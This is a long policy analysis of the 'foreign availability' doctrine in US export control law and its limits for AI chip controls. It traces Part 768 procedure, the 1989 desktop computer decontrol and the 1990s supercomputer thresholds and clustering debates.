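# Foreign availability arguments and the limits of AI chip export controls

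## What foreign availability means and why it matters for AI chips

In United States export control law, foreign availability means that a buyer can get comparable goods from non-US sources in quantities large enough to make a US control ineffective. Suppose the US government refuses to let an American company ship a computer-controlled milling machine to a factory in China, and the factory buys an equally good machine from Taiwan. The American company loses a sale, and the factory still gets the capability that the refusal was meant to deny it.

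In July 2009 the Commerce Department assessed five-axis machine tools, which can make parts for missiles and aircraft engines, and found foreign availability for some of them in China and Taiwan. According to *The Export Administration Act*, a 2010 Congressional Research Service report, the department recommended decontrol for those destinations, which means removing the license requirement. Companies now make the same kind of argument about AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, has argued that Chinese customers can turn to Huawei.

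### Who decides

An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item abroad or requires a government license to do so. Most disputes over foreign availability concern dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress has delegated power over these exports to the President, most recently in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the regulations, keeps the list of controlled items and decides on license applications. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can review any application. If they disagree with Commerce, they can appeal through a series of interagency committees and finally to the President.

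Presidents also intervene directly. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. A January 2026 BIS rule then replaced a presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

Only 0.4% of US exports by value needed a license in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). BIS reviewed 32,993 applications for tangible goods that year and denied just over 1% of them, in part because exporters know which sales it would refuse and do not apply. Exporters therefore often have more to gain from changing which goods need a license than from contesting a denial.

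### Why chips became the main lever

Compute governance means influencing who can build and run advanced AI by regulating access to the chips and data centers it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why chips suit this purpose. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a lot of power. Because chips are physical objects, a government can keep them from a buyer far more easily than it can restrict data, algorithms or trained models. Officials can also count chips and measure their performance. A few companies dominate several production steps, including design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuit patterns.

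AI chips also matter strategically. The American Action Forum points out in *Beyond Chips* that China is strong in data, manufacturing capacity and human capital, which leaves compute as one of the few inputs to AI that the United States can withhold. US controls have since expanded beyond chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) traces the expansion from advanced chips in October 2022 to the weights of the most advanced closed models in a January 2025 framework, which the government later rescinded. In 2026, a letter required a license before Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could go to any foreign person.

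Export controls on chips usually set a performance threshold above which a chip needs a license. After BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia made versions for China, the A800 and H800, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. BIS rewrote the threshold in 2023 to cover those versions, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the new threshold, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes.

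Export controls on AI chips depend on buyers having no other supplier. If a second country makes comparable chips in volume, the United States can no longer cut off a buyer on its own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says domestic chip production in other countries would remove the present opportunity for control. It also names algorithmic progress as a threat, since better methods reduce the number of chips that dangerous AI requires and could defeat chip controls even without foreign chips.

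### The four legal criteria

The formal test is in Part 768 of the export regulations, which appears on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* page. A claim must meet all four criteria:

- The item is available in fact: the country in question makes it, or can obtain it from a third country.
- It comes from a non-US source, meaning a supplier outside US jurisdiction.
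- The quantity is sufficient to make the US control ineffective.
- The quality is comparable. BIS looks at function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, along with anything else that bears on the purpose of the control.

Most of the difficulty in assessing foreign availability for AI chips concerns quality and quantity. Whether a foreign chip is comparable in quality depends on which American chip the exporter wants to sell. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) rates the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best. Both can be true because the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip.

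Even when a foreign chip nearly matches a US chip in quality, foreign availability also depends on quantity. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to one million chips, which would provide about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself that year.

The regulations also define sufficient quantity in a way that is hard to apply to AI chips. For a "controlled country", a category that includes China, the quantity has to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would add nothing significant to its military potential. It is much harder to estimate how many AI chips would be enough than how many machine tools an arms industry needs, because a developer with more chips can train larger models or run more copies of them.

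If Commerce finds foreign availability, it must remove the national security control or approve the license, unless the President decides to keep the control anyway, which is called a national security override. After an override, the President must negotiate with the governments of the supplying countries to end the foreign supply.

Part 768 covers only controls imposed for national security reasons. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) traced the license requirement for advanced chips to the section of the regulations on regional stability, which counts as a foreign policy ground. A formal finding of foreign availability would therefore not by itself lift that requirement.

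Part 768 dates from the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress repealed that act in 2018 but kept its regulations in force, and it wrote a looser principle into the new statute. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4811(6), unilateral controls are generally less effective at keeping an item from buyers when it is "widely available from foreign sources", and the government should limit unilateral controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. Congress did not define "widely available" there or attach a procedure or remedy. An exporter can cite the provision against almost any unilateral control, but an official can answer that the control protects a specific interest.

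### Four claims that people run together

Exporters who claim that comparable goods exist usually also argue that nobody can control the technology, that the control will create competitors, and that lost sales will harm American research. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Place in US law |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Comparable foreign goods exist now | Named products, measured performance, production volumes, sales to the country in question | Foreign availability under Part 768 |
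| 2. US goods are too widespread to control | Units in circulation, number of sellers, rates of smuggling and resale, results of enforcement | No general ground for decontrol |
| 3. The control will cause foreign rivals to grow | An estimate of how rivals would have grown without the control, and of when they will catch up | A consideration when the government identifies emerging technologies |
| 4. Lost sales will weaken US research and leadership | Revenue lost after sales to other buyers, and the effect of that revenue on research | A general policy that officials must weigh |

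Only the first is foreign availability in the legal sense. It concerns present facts, most of which an outsider can check. Part 768 allows catalogs, operating manuals, trade articles, photographs and eyewitness accounts as evidence, though a catalog proves only that someone offers a product and gives little indication of how many the factory can deliver. Some critics object to the test even when the evidence is accurate, because it makes American policy depend on what the least careful supplier is willing to sell. One nonproliferation advocate told Congress around 2000 that it would permit the sale of "anything a controlled country can purchase from a rogue buyer".

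The second claim, uncontrollability, can be true of an item that only American companies make. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US*, an opinion piece, cites reports that smugglers took tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024. It adds that Chinese developers such as ByteDance and Alibaba rent large volumes of American computing power in Southeast Asia. None of this is foreign availability, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Assessments* page describes the test in terms of an item of non-US origin, and a chip from Nvidia is American even when it is smuggled.

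Bills in Congress around 2000 would have created a "mass market" ground for decontrol, covering goods that companies sell in large volume or to many buyers. They failed, partly because some members feared the wholesale decontrol of sensitive items. Leakage can also be a reason to strengthen enforcement rather than decontrol. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) attributes leakage to inefficient enforcement and a shortage of resources, and proposes checks on where exported chips end up. According to the paper, a determined smuggler could evade any single check, but each one adds cost, and the costs compound. To justify decontrol on the basis of leakage, an exporter would have to show that better enforcement could not fix the problem at a reasonable cost.

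The third claim is a forecast. It implies that comparable goods do not yet exist in sufficient quantity, because foreign rivals still have to grow. Companies were already making this argument in 1969, according to the record of a House hearing quoted by the Congressional Research Service. They complained that officials treated the better quality of an American product as a reason to refuse a license. The companies said that this quality was what won them the business, and that the market would shut them out once competitors caught up. This is a reasonable commercial worry, but it works against the companies under the legal test, because a larger American lead weakens the claim that foreign products are of comparable quality.

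It is hard to tell how China's AI chip industry would have developed without export controls. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance in chips. But CSIS also calls that drive long-standing, and the Chinese government set a goal in 2014 of having a world-leading chip industry by 2030, eight years before the United States restricted the A100. Some of the growth since 2022 would have happened anyway, and the claim that controls accelerated it depends on how much. Even a correct forecast that foreign alternatives will emerge doesn't settle whether to impose controls. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* observes that export controls have had limited long-run success in stopping technology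 from spreading, but a government may want them for the years of delay.

The fourth claim, as the Congressional Research Service reported it in 2010, is that sales of current technology pay for the next generation. If foreign companies take those sales, they can invest more and narrow the American lead. This would also hurt the armed forces, because they now buy much of their technology off the shelf. Critics answered that selling advanced technology to potentially hostile states does not make the United States safer, and that the Defense Department could pay for the research it needs.

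The size of the loss depends on whether the company can sell the same goods to someone else. For AI chips, that is a serious possibility. The January 2026 rule requires applicants to certify that exports to China will not reduce supply to US customers, a condition that would make little sense if chips were plentiful.

The third and fourth claims have some basis in law. In section 4811 of the U.S. Code, Congress required full consideration of the economic impact of controls and tied American technological leadership to competitiveness in global markets. Section 4817 requires the government, when it identifies emerging technologies to control, to consider their development abroad, the effect of controls on their development at home, and whether controls would limit their spread. No particular finding on these factors obliges officials to lift controls.

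Officials use the fourth claim too. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the way for H200 sales, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a BIS press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The strength of that argument doesn't depend on whether Huawei makes chips.

### What a successful claim changes

A claim of foreign availability can limit compute governance in several ways, some much broader than others. In the narrowest case, an exporter that BIS has refused a license can claim that the buyer has a foreign alternative, and a successful claim covers only the items, countries and quantities in that application. Part 768 rules out approval if the sale would itself make the control ineffective, which prevents an exporter from weakening a control through repeated individual sales.

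A foreign availability claim can also lead to license exemptions for particular countries. In May 2009 BIS lifted some license requirements for 36 allied countries on uncooled thermal imaging cameras, including the kind firefighters use. The same rule tightened controls on more advanced cameras. The Congressional Research Service treats this as some evidence that the system can respond to foreign availability, though an industry source complained that the change had taken six years.

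Raising a threshold goes further, since a whole class of products no longer needs a license under that control. The government did this repeatedly for computers in the 1990s. If doing so for AI chips proved to be a mistake, it would be hard to undo, because a later rule can stop new shipments but cannot bring back chips already in a Chinese data center.

Finally, the argument can prevent a rule from being written or narrow it during drafting. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on how to control emerging technologies, including AI and advanced computing as candidates. It asked how developed each technology was abroad and how controls would affect American leadership. Industry groups urged it to keep any controls narrow, and by late 2019 press reports suggested that BIS would control discrete items instead of broad categories. In January 2020 it controlled one such item, software for automating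 the analysis of geospatial imagery. Foreign supply was one of several considerations, and its influence is unclear from the outcome alone.

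## Desktop computers and the formal procedure, 1979 to 1989

Until the 1970s, Congress let the executive branch control exports whether or not the buyer could get the same goods elsewhere. In 1977 it directed the President not to control such goods unless national security required it, and it kept that principle in the Export Administration Act of 1979. This history comes from *Export Controls* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress. The United States then aimed its controls mainly at the Soviet Union and its allies. It coordinated them through CoCom, an informal committee of U.S. and allied governments that had operated since 1949 and had 17 members by 1989.

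The Commerce Department did not set up a formal program to assess foreign availability until 1983. That June, the Senate Banking Committee urged Commerce and Defense to stop working in competition, in a report now in the Reagan Library's *JGR/Export Administration* file. The committee wanted them to share a database because Commerce understood markets and Defense understood weapons. It also wanted the annual review of the control list to include foreign availability. But it did not want to loosen controls across the board. Its bill also strengthened enforcement, and its report described how an official of a Polish state-owned company in the United States had obtained information on several American defense systems.

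Congress amended the Act in 1985, mainly because members wanted fewer products controlled. The amendments required Commerce to turn its small foreign availability division into a full office and to write regulations for assessments. They also gave Commerce 90 days to act when a Technical Advisory Committee, a group that advises the government on controls in one technical area, certified that an item was available abroad. By May 1987 the new office had 19 staff and an annual budget of about $1.2 million to investigate factories around the world.

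### How a claim moves through Part 768

Under the current Part 768, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), any party can ask BIS at any time to assess whether an item should be decontrolled. A company contesting a license denial made on national security grounds must file within 90 days. A Technical Advisory Committee can certify foreign availability, but only to controlled countries. The Secretary of Commerce can also start an assessment without a request. The procedure does not cover encryption items that moved from the munitions list to Commerce's list in 1996.

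The deadline, and who can ask the President to override a positive finding, depend on how the assessment began:

| How the assessment begins | Deadline for Commerce's determination | Who can recommend an override |
|---|---|---|
| Claim by a company or other party | 4 months, with the outcome published within 5 | The head of any agency |
| Certification by a Technical Advisory Committee | 90 days | The Secretary of Commerce |
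| The Secretary's own initiative | None | The head of any agency |

A claimant has to address all four legal criteria and should supply as much evidence as it can. BIS warns that one piece of evidence is usually not enough to meet a criterion. Evidence that an item is available in fact might include sales receipts, shipping documents or a letter from a foreign official confirming that the supplier's government would allow the sale. Evidence of quality might include a sample of the foreign product or an independent laboratory's comparison. Evidence of quantity can include serial production, spare factory capacity and estimates of the buying country's needs.

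BIS then decides whether the claim has enough support to justify an assessment. If it does not, BIS looks for more evidence, including from the claimant. The four-month period starts only when BIS decides the support is sufficient, so a claimant can wait much longer than four months after filing.

Once the assessment begins, BIS announces it in the *Federal Register* and notifies Defense, State and the intelligence agencies, which have to provide any relevant information they hold. They can read the source material and comment on drafts. BIS then makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Commerce, who considers the other departments' views before deciding but does not need their consent under Part 768.

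If the Secretary finds no foreign availability, the claimant can appeal. If the Secretary finds that it exists, Commerce decontrols the item or approves the license, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse that license or the President issues a national security override. For an item under multilateral control, Commerce can first spend up to four months consulting allies. When Commerce decontrols an item, the Secretary must also remove national security controls on similar but less capable items. BIS can reopen the question if the facts change, for instance if the foreign supplier stops production.

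An override lasts six months, the time allowed for the required negotiations with the supplying countries. The President can extend it by up to 12 months after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If a claimant or the Secretary began the case, BIS must publish the reasons for the override and an estimate of the economic impact. Nobody can appeal an override, but if the negotiations fail, BIS must remove the license requirement for the affected destinations.

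The President can therefore use an override to keep a control for at most 18 months unless the foreign supply ends. That might be enough time to persuade an ally to adopt the same control. It is unlikely to help when the supplier is the country the control targets, since the President would have to persuade that country to stop making the product for itself.

### What the auditors found in 1988

By July 1987 Commerce had begun 35 formal assessments and completed nine. Two led to decontrol on grounds of foreign availability: automatic wafer saws, which cut silicon wafers into chips, and a type of infrared laser detector. In three cases, including one on floppy disks, Commerce concluded that the existing rules did not require a license. It found no foreign availability in the other four.

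The nine completed cases took an average of 16 months, with a median of 12 and a range of 6 to 28. Some unfinished cases were much older, including one that had been open for 47 months. GAO compared these times with the 90 days that it said the Act and the regulations envisioned. Commerce objected that the Act set a 90-day limit only for cases certified by advisory committees. That was correct, but Commerce's own regulations set the same target for other claims. Commerce was also exceeding the limit in committee cases, seven of which had taken an average of eight months even though three were still open.

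Commerce also disputed the number of completed cases. It counted 67 of 84 assessments as finished by October 1987, including studies for CoCom reviews and other internal purposes. GAO counted a case as complete only when Commerce published a determination, which is the more useful measure for an exporter waiting to make a sale.

Gathering evidence took longest, with a median of seven months in the 19 cases that had reached the draft stage and 28 months in one of them. The best evidence would have been the foreign manufacturer's sales and component records and the Soviet bloc's military requirements, but neither the manufacturer nor the buyer was likely to share them with the US government. Commerce relied instead on brochures, trade publications, visits to manufacturers and intelligence reports. GAO examined seven of the drafts and concluded that this was probably the best evidence realistically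 available, but it did not judge whether Commerce's conclusions were right.

The auditors found that Commerce essentially assumed an item came from a non-US source unless there was clear evidence that it contained controlled American components. Analysts searched licensing records and asked US manufacturers, but if they found no such evidence, they treated the criterion as met.

Defense's evidence was no better. In the two disputed cases GAO examined, it was "generally inconclusive" and came mainly from the knowledge of Defense's engineers and consultants. The two departments also disagreed about how to share files. Commerce said Defense staff could read them at its offices, but Defense said it lacked the people to do that and wanted photocopies. The Energy Department did send staff, who copied a safe full of material on foreign computers.

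GAO also concluded that Commerce was reluctant to publish a determination without Defense's agreement. Defense often disputed drafts that found foreign availability and had never opposed a draft that found none. Commerce had still not finished ten cases in which its draft found foreign availability and Defense had replied. In one of them, Defense had replied more than three years earlier. Commerce denied any reluctance and said national security required it to consider Defense's arguments fully. GAO inferred the reluctance from delays, and some delays occurred even when the departments agreed. But Commerce had proposed an amendment to make clear that it did not need other agencies' approval, which suggests that its authority was in doubt in practice.

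Presidential review was not the main obstacle. When Defense sought overrides in four cases, the White House considered them for about four months, and in June 1987 the President declined to issue three of the overrides. One of the three concerned 16-bit microcomputers, a class that included many office machines of the period. That October, CoCom lifted its controls on exporting these to the Soviet bloc as part of a wider review. By early 1988 Commerce had still not published its own finding, because its lawyers and Defense were holding it up over the wording of the rule.

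Companies told the auditors that they would make little use of the program unless it produced decontrols. Consistent with that, seven of the ten industry claims arrived after March 1987, when Commerce completed its first decontrol. Both houses of Congress passed bills to make Commerce act faster by ending the license requirement if it missed a deadline, which was 120 days in the Senate version and 180 in the House version. Part 768 now has a four-month deadline, but missing it does not end the license requirement.

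### The desktop computer decision of July 1989

The next dispute over office computers concerned IBM AT-class machines, most of which used Intel's 80286 processor or an equivalent. TIME described them as ten times as powerful as the older models companies could already ship without special approval. American manufacturers said Asian competitors were selling similar computers to the Soviet bloc with few restrictions. Commerce and Defense argued over the controls for 18 months, and Defense repeatedly opposed any change.

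On July 18, 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced a finding of foreign availability. Companies would no longer need a license to ship the computers to non-communist countries, and the United States would ask CoCom to end the restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc. Commerce had identified suppliers in 11 countries. *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*, an article in *Physics Today*, put the number of vendors at 70, all outside CoCom. Michael Liikala, a regional director for Commerce's export bureau, cited evidence that some of the machines were assembled within the bloc, in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and said it would be "silly" to recommend against American sales there.

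The finding allowed Commerce to act alone. Officials said in the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets* that a formal policy change would have needed the Pentagon's approval, but the Secretary of Commerce could issue a finding on his own authority. They added that Commerce did not have to notify Defense or the President in advance. The auditors had reported in February 1988 that Commerce hesitated to publish findings over Defense's objections, but it did publish this one.

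Defense Secretary Dick Cheney objected publicly the next day, partly to correct reports that he had met Mosbacher and approved the decision. He said the sales would give the Soviets "significant capabilities they do not now possess" and that he would have preferred to allow only less sophisticated computers. President Bush's spokesman then said Bush supported Mosbacher. An aide to Cheney told TIME that Cheney would not ask Bush to reverse the decision, which made an override unlikely.

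CoCom's agreement was almost certain, since the United States had been the only member opposed to the sales. Some European governments wanted much broader decontrol, and the compromise that took effect on August 15 went further than Mosbacher had, adding laptops and a more capable desktop, the IBM PS/2 Model 50. Commerce had left laptops out of its foreign availability study at the Pentagon's insistence, according to *PC Glasnost* (Kelley, 1989). *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold* (Lachica, 1989) noted that Japan stood to benefit, because Toshiba and NEC were leading laptop makers.

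The final order kept controls on military versions of portable computers and certain graphics workstations, and on machines with the faster Intel 80386 processor. Exporters had to ship complete systems, so that buyers could not obtain loose components for other uses. The order also capped main memory at 39 megabits, or about 5 megabytes.

The change had other causes besides foreign availability. In December 1988 a National Research Council panel had urged the government to end export controls on most computers but keep them on supercomputers of compelling military importance. Commerce sources told *Physics Today* that the panel had influenced Mosbacher. The announcement also came shortly after Bush visited Poland and Hungary and promised to open up high-technology trade. Allied governments were already pressing for looser controls. Britain had refused even to submit to CoCom a British firm's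 contract to build a factory in Soviet Armenia that might produce 25,000 industrial microcomputers a year.

### Testing the finding against the four criteria

There was strong evidence that the computers were available in fact. Companies in Taiwan and Singapore were selling relatively advanced machines to Soviet-bloc buyers, and factories in two bloc countries were assembling them. Other evidence from the time was less relevant. In 1986, for example, smugglers moved American workstations through Belgium and Vienna toward the bloc, but because the machines were American, this was a failure of enforcement rather than evidence of foreign availability.

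Comparable quality was also easy to establish for this product. Manufacturers built clones to match IBM's machines, and buyers could compare them model by model. Commerce had set its threshold below the best American computers, so it did not have to show that foreign companies could match an 80386 machine.

The non-US source criterion is less clear-cut, because a computer assembled in Hungary could have contained a processor and other important parts from elsewhere, including the United States. Under Part 768, a claimant is supposed to identify any controlled American components in the foreign product. Commerce's practice was to assume foreign origin unless it found evidence to the contrary, so this criterion would have been easy to meet. The number of independent vendors made that assumption more reasonable, though many vendors can depend on one chip supplier.

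Quantity was the weakest part of the public case. The legal test is whether foreign supply would meet the bloc's military needs, and a count of 70 vendors does not show how many computers they could deliver. But by the end of 1988, nearly 100 million personal computers were in use worldwide, and scores of companies in a dozen countries were making them. An Apple spokesman doubted that the Soviet bloc had enough hard currency to buy many computers from anyone. If he was right, foreign vendors could probably have supplied as many as the bloc could afford.

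The Defense Department was right that the number of computers mattered, as it does with AI chips. Current and former Pentagon officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets could link the computers in large networks, which would speed up research and improve military logistics and communications. Thousands of connected desktop computers could add a good deal to Soviet power even if a single one added little. A threshold based on one machine's performance doesn't account for this, and neither does evidence that a buyer can find a few comparable machines abroad.

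However, if Taiwanese and other vendors could supply thousands of machines, the Soviets could build the network without American ones. To rebut the finding, Defense needed evidence that foreign production was too small, or that the foreign machines were too unreliable or too hard to connect. In public, the officials mostly argued about what the Soviets could do with the computers.

One of their examples weakened the case for controlling AT-class machines. A former official said American forces used the Apple II to plan the targeting of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe. The Apple II, an 8-bit computer first sold in 1977, was far less capable than an IBM AT. If it was good enough for that task, controlling AT-class machines would not have kept the Soviets from doing the same.

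An override was the legal way to keep a control on something both widely available and dangerous. But the government would have had to negotiate successfully, within 18 months, with suppliers in 11 countries outside CoCom, some of them in the Soviet bloc. China was another difficult case because it supplied equivalent computers and was also a country to which the West restricted sales.

On the public evidence, Commerce was probably right about desktops, though there is some doubt about components and production volumes. The case for laptops is harder to judge because Commerce's original study did not cover them, and they entered the order through bargaining among allies. The decision's effect on Soviet military power is also hard to judge, because the communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall within months.

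### The procedure after the 2018 repeal

The Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, as the law firm Hogan Lovells (2018) noted, and the government kept the export regulations in force under emergency powers. In August 2018, Congress repealed all but three sections of the act, which concern sanctions, according to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title. The repeal removed sections 5(f) and 5(h), which had required the government to assess foreign availability and had set the terms for doing so.

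Part 768 survived the repeal because a transition clause in the U.S. Code keeps regulations that were in effect that day in force until the government modifies, supersedes, sets aside or revokes them. BIS still accepts claims under Part 768. But the specific statutory duty behind it is gone, so BIS could probably narrow or withdraw the procedure without asking Congress. While sections 5(f) and 5(h) were in force, a rule could not have removed the duties they imposed.

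The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not updated the text to reflect any of this. Its *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance* still cites the repealed sections as the agency's authority. As of June 2026, Part 768 still gave the "former COCOM regime" up to four months to review proposals, although CoCom dissolved in March 1994. Its list of controlled countries still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, now NATO members. In practice, BIS turns to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral group that replaced CoCom, when it wants other governments to lift a control.

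Commerce used the procedure regularly for only a few years. In December 1989 the Federal Register (1989) carried notices of two assessments of polycrystalline silicon, the raw material for silicon wafers. Tech Monitor reported that the director of Commerce's foreign availability office announced a higher licensing threshold for computers in the early 1990s. In May 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration (1994), as BIS was then called, announced a policy decision on the foreign availability of telecommunications.

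The next known assessment began in September 2014, after SEMI, a trade association for chip equipment makers, filed a claim about etching tools made in China. SEMI called it the first of its kind in more than 20 years in a statement published in Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMI Wins Semiconductor Etch Equipment Export Control Ruling*. Commerce published a positive determination in February 2015. The notices that opened and closed that case are the only ones listed on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Office of Technology Evaluation* page.

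## High-performance computers, 1993 to 2001

When Commerce decontrolled desktop computers in 1989, it argued that foreign companies were already selling them. In the 1990s the government loosened controls on far more powerful computers, most of them American. Officials now argued mainly that these machines had become too common, and too easy to move and upgrade, for a license requirement to keep them from anyone. This was a claim of uncontrollability, and the President could act on it because, as GAO noted in 1998, the law did not require a finding of foreign availability before he relaxed a control.

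### MTOPS and the rising threshold

The controls depended on one measure of computer power, "composite theoretical performance", expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CoCom adopted the formula for it in June 1990. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, explain that the formula takes account of how fast a computer's processing elements work, the length of the numbers they handle and, to a lesser extent, how quickly data move inside the machine. It leaves out software, so two computers with the same rating can perform very differently on a real problem. The formula was attractive because it was simple enough for anyone who knew a computer's hardware to calculate its rating.

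Adding processors raises a computer's rating almost in proportion. In manufacturers' estimates that GAO collected in 1999, a computer with one 550-megahertz Intel Pentium III Xeon chip was rated at 1,283 MTOPS, and each additional chip added about 1,100. A computer with eight was rated at 8,983.

The United States and Japan had coordinated their supercomputer exports since 1984, at first through a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they switched to a threshold of 195 MTOPS. Workstations soon exceeded it, including those made by Silicon Graphics, where an employee challenged President Clinton to raise the limit when he visited in early 1993. That September the administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS as part of a plan to promote exports. After talks, the two countries agreed on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994. By 1998 a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II had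 a rating of about 408 MTOPS, roughly twice the supercomputer threshold of five years earlier.

### The four tiers of January 1996

In October 1995 Clinton announced a larger change, which took effect the following January. It sorted countries into four tiers according to the risk that officials saw in selling to them:

| Tier | Countries | License requirement from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | None at any level |
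| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland, South Africa and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for everyone |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | Near-total embargo |

A civilian university in Beijing could therefore buy a 6,000-MTOPS computer without a license, while a Chinese military institute needed a license for anything over 2,000. The exporter had to decide which kind of buyer it had. This was often difficult in China, and some of the relevant information was available only to the US government.

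Commerce administered the new rules, but William Reinsch, its under secretary for export administration, told a Senate hearing in September 1998 that the President had adopted the Defense Department's proposal (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). He said the Pentagon depended on American computer makers for advanced equipment but provided less than 10% of their business, so it wanted them to earn money abroad and spend it on research. The military was making the argument from lost sales and leadership as a customer of the industry.

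### The Stanford study

The main analysis behind the decision was the study by Goodman and colleagues, which Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control published in November 1995. Officials at Commerce and Defense sponsored it, and a Commerce contract paid for it, with further support from the Carnegie Corporation and the universities involved. The team had about three months. They interviewed people who used computers for military work and drew on a Defense Department database of about 700 applications. Manufacturers gave them corporate data and their view of where the industry was going.

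The authors argued that controls on computers make sense only if three conditions hold: some important military problems require high-performance computers, some country of concern is able to work on those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. From these premises they derived a range for the threshold. The lower bound was the power of the best machine that a country of concern could get despite controls, either by building it or because nobody could block its import. The upper bound was the power required by the least demanding military application that needed more than that.

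"Building on the Basics", a 1995 Stanford study, put the lower bound for an enforceable control threshold at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. It forecast that the bound would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Officials and auditors usually gave the 7,500 figure as 7,000. One group of military research applications began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of applications used in military operations began at about 10,000. If the forecast was right, controls would stop protecting the research group within two years.

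The study admitted that "uncontrollable" had no precise definition, because people disagree about how much cost and effort is tolerable. It named six qualities that make a computer hard to track:

- Size: a small machine is easier to move and does not need a special room or liquid cooling.
- Age: owners replace and resell machines after a few years, and the maker may not know where the old ones go.
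- Scalability: a buyer can start with a small, unrestricted machine and add processors later.
- Numbers in the field: companies' estimates of when tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand.
- Dealers: when a maker sells through resellers, no single company follows the machine from factory to user.
- Entry price: below about half a million dollars, many universities and corporate departments can buy one.

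A machine could have all six qualities and still come only from the United States. The study's leading examples of uncontrollable computers, the Silicon Graphics Challenge and the Cray CS6400, were both American. The study also surveyed the computers that Russia, China and India had built for themselves and found that the uncontrollable American machines had overtaken most, if not all, of them. Engineers in those countries increasingly relied on Western chips. The study was fairly good evidence against foreign availability, and a claim based on it would have failed the requirement in Part 768 that the goods come from a non-US source.

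The argument that these computers were uncontrollable also had a weakness. Cray and Silicon Graphics were confident that they still knew where nearly all of the machines were, but they could not know how many processors an owner had added. The Cray model accepted new processors while it was running, and a buyer could get an entry-level version of such a machine for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, when the full configuration might cost over a million. But a government can deal with upgrades by changing the rule, for instance by rating each computer at the highest performance it can reach. A 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, considered this approach. According to GAO, the licensing changes the study recommended would have made such computers controllable again.

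### Clustering

Clustering means joining many small computers so they work together like a powerful one. It seemed to undermine any export threshold set for single machines, because a buyer could assemble a cluster from ordinary workstations, standard network cables and free software from the internet. Pentagon officials had raised a similar worry in 1989 about networks of desktop computers.

Goodman and colleagues agreed that most clusters could not be controlled, but they did not base the threshold on them. The connections between clustered workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside an integrated machine, in both capacity and delay. This matters little for jobs that split into independent pieces, such as rendering separate parts of an image, but a great deal for weather prediction, where each processor repeatedly depends on results from the others. Some studies had found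 that clusters of up to about 16 workstations could match integrated machines on many applications, but these did not include all the militarily important ones.

Three years later the experts still disagreed about how mature the technology was. A GAO official told the Senate hearing that the slowest part of a cluster holds back the rest, and that the Stanford authors still did not think clustering should drive the thresholds. Reinsch was more impressed by clustering, and pointed out that volunteers had broken a 56-bit encryption code by getting thousands of computers to work on it together. But trying every key is a job that splits into independent pieces, so it is weak evidence about the problems that clusters handled badly.

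### What the auditors found

Senator Thad Cochran asked GAO to examine the basis for the 1996 decision after learning that Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American computers. In two reports published in September 1998, GAO examined whether the government had good enough information to choose a threshold, but did not try to work out what the right one would have been.

GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis behind the study's conclusion on controllability. The study described the cost of controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS as no longer tolerable but did not try to calculate it. Its thresholds for the six factors were vague. GAO wanted data on the machines in use, an estimate of what enforcement would cost, and a comparison with alternatives such as revised licensing procedures.

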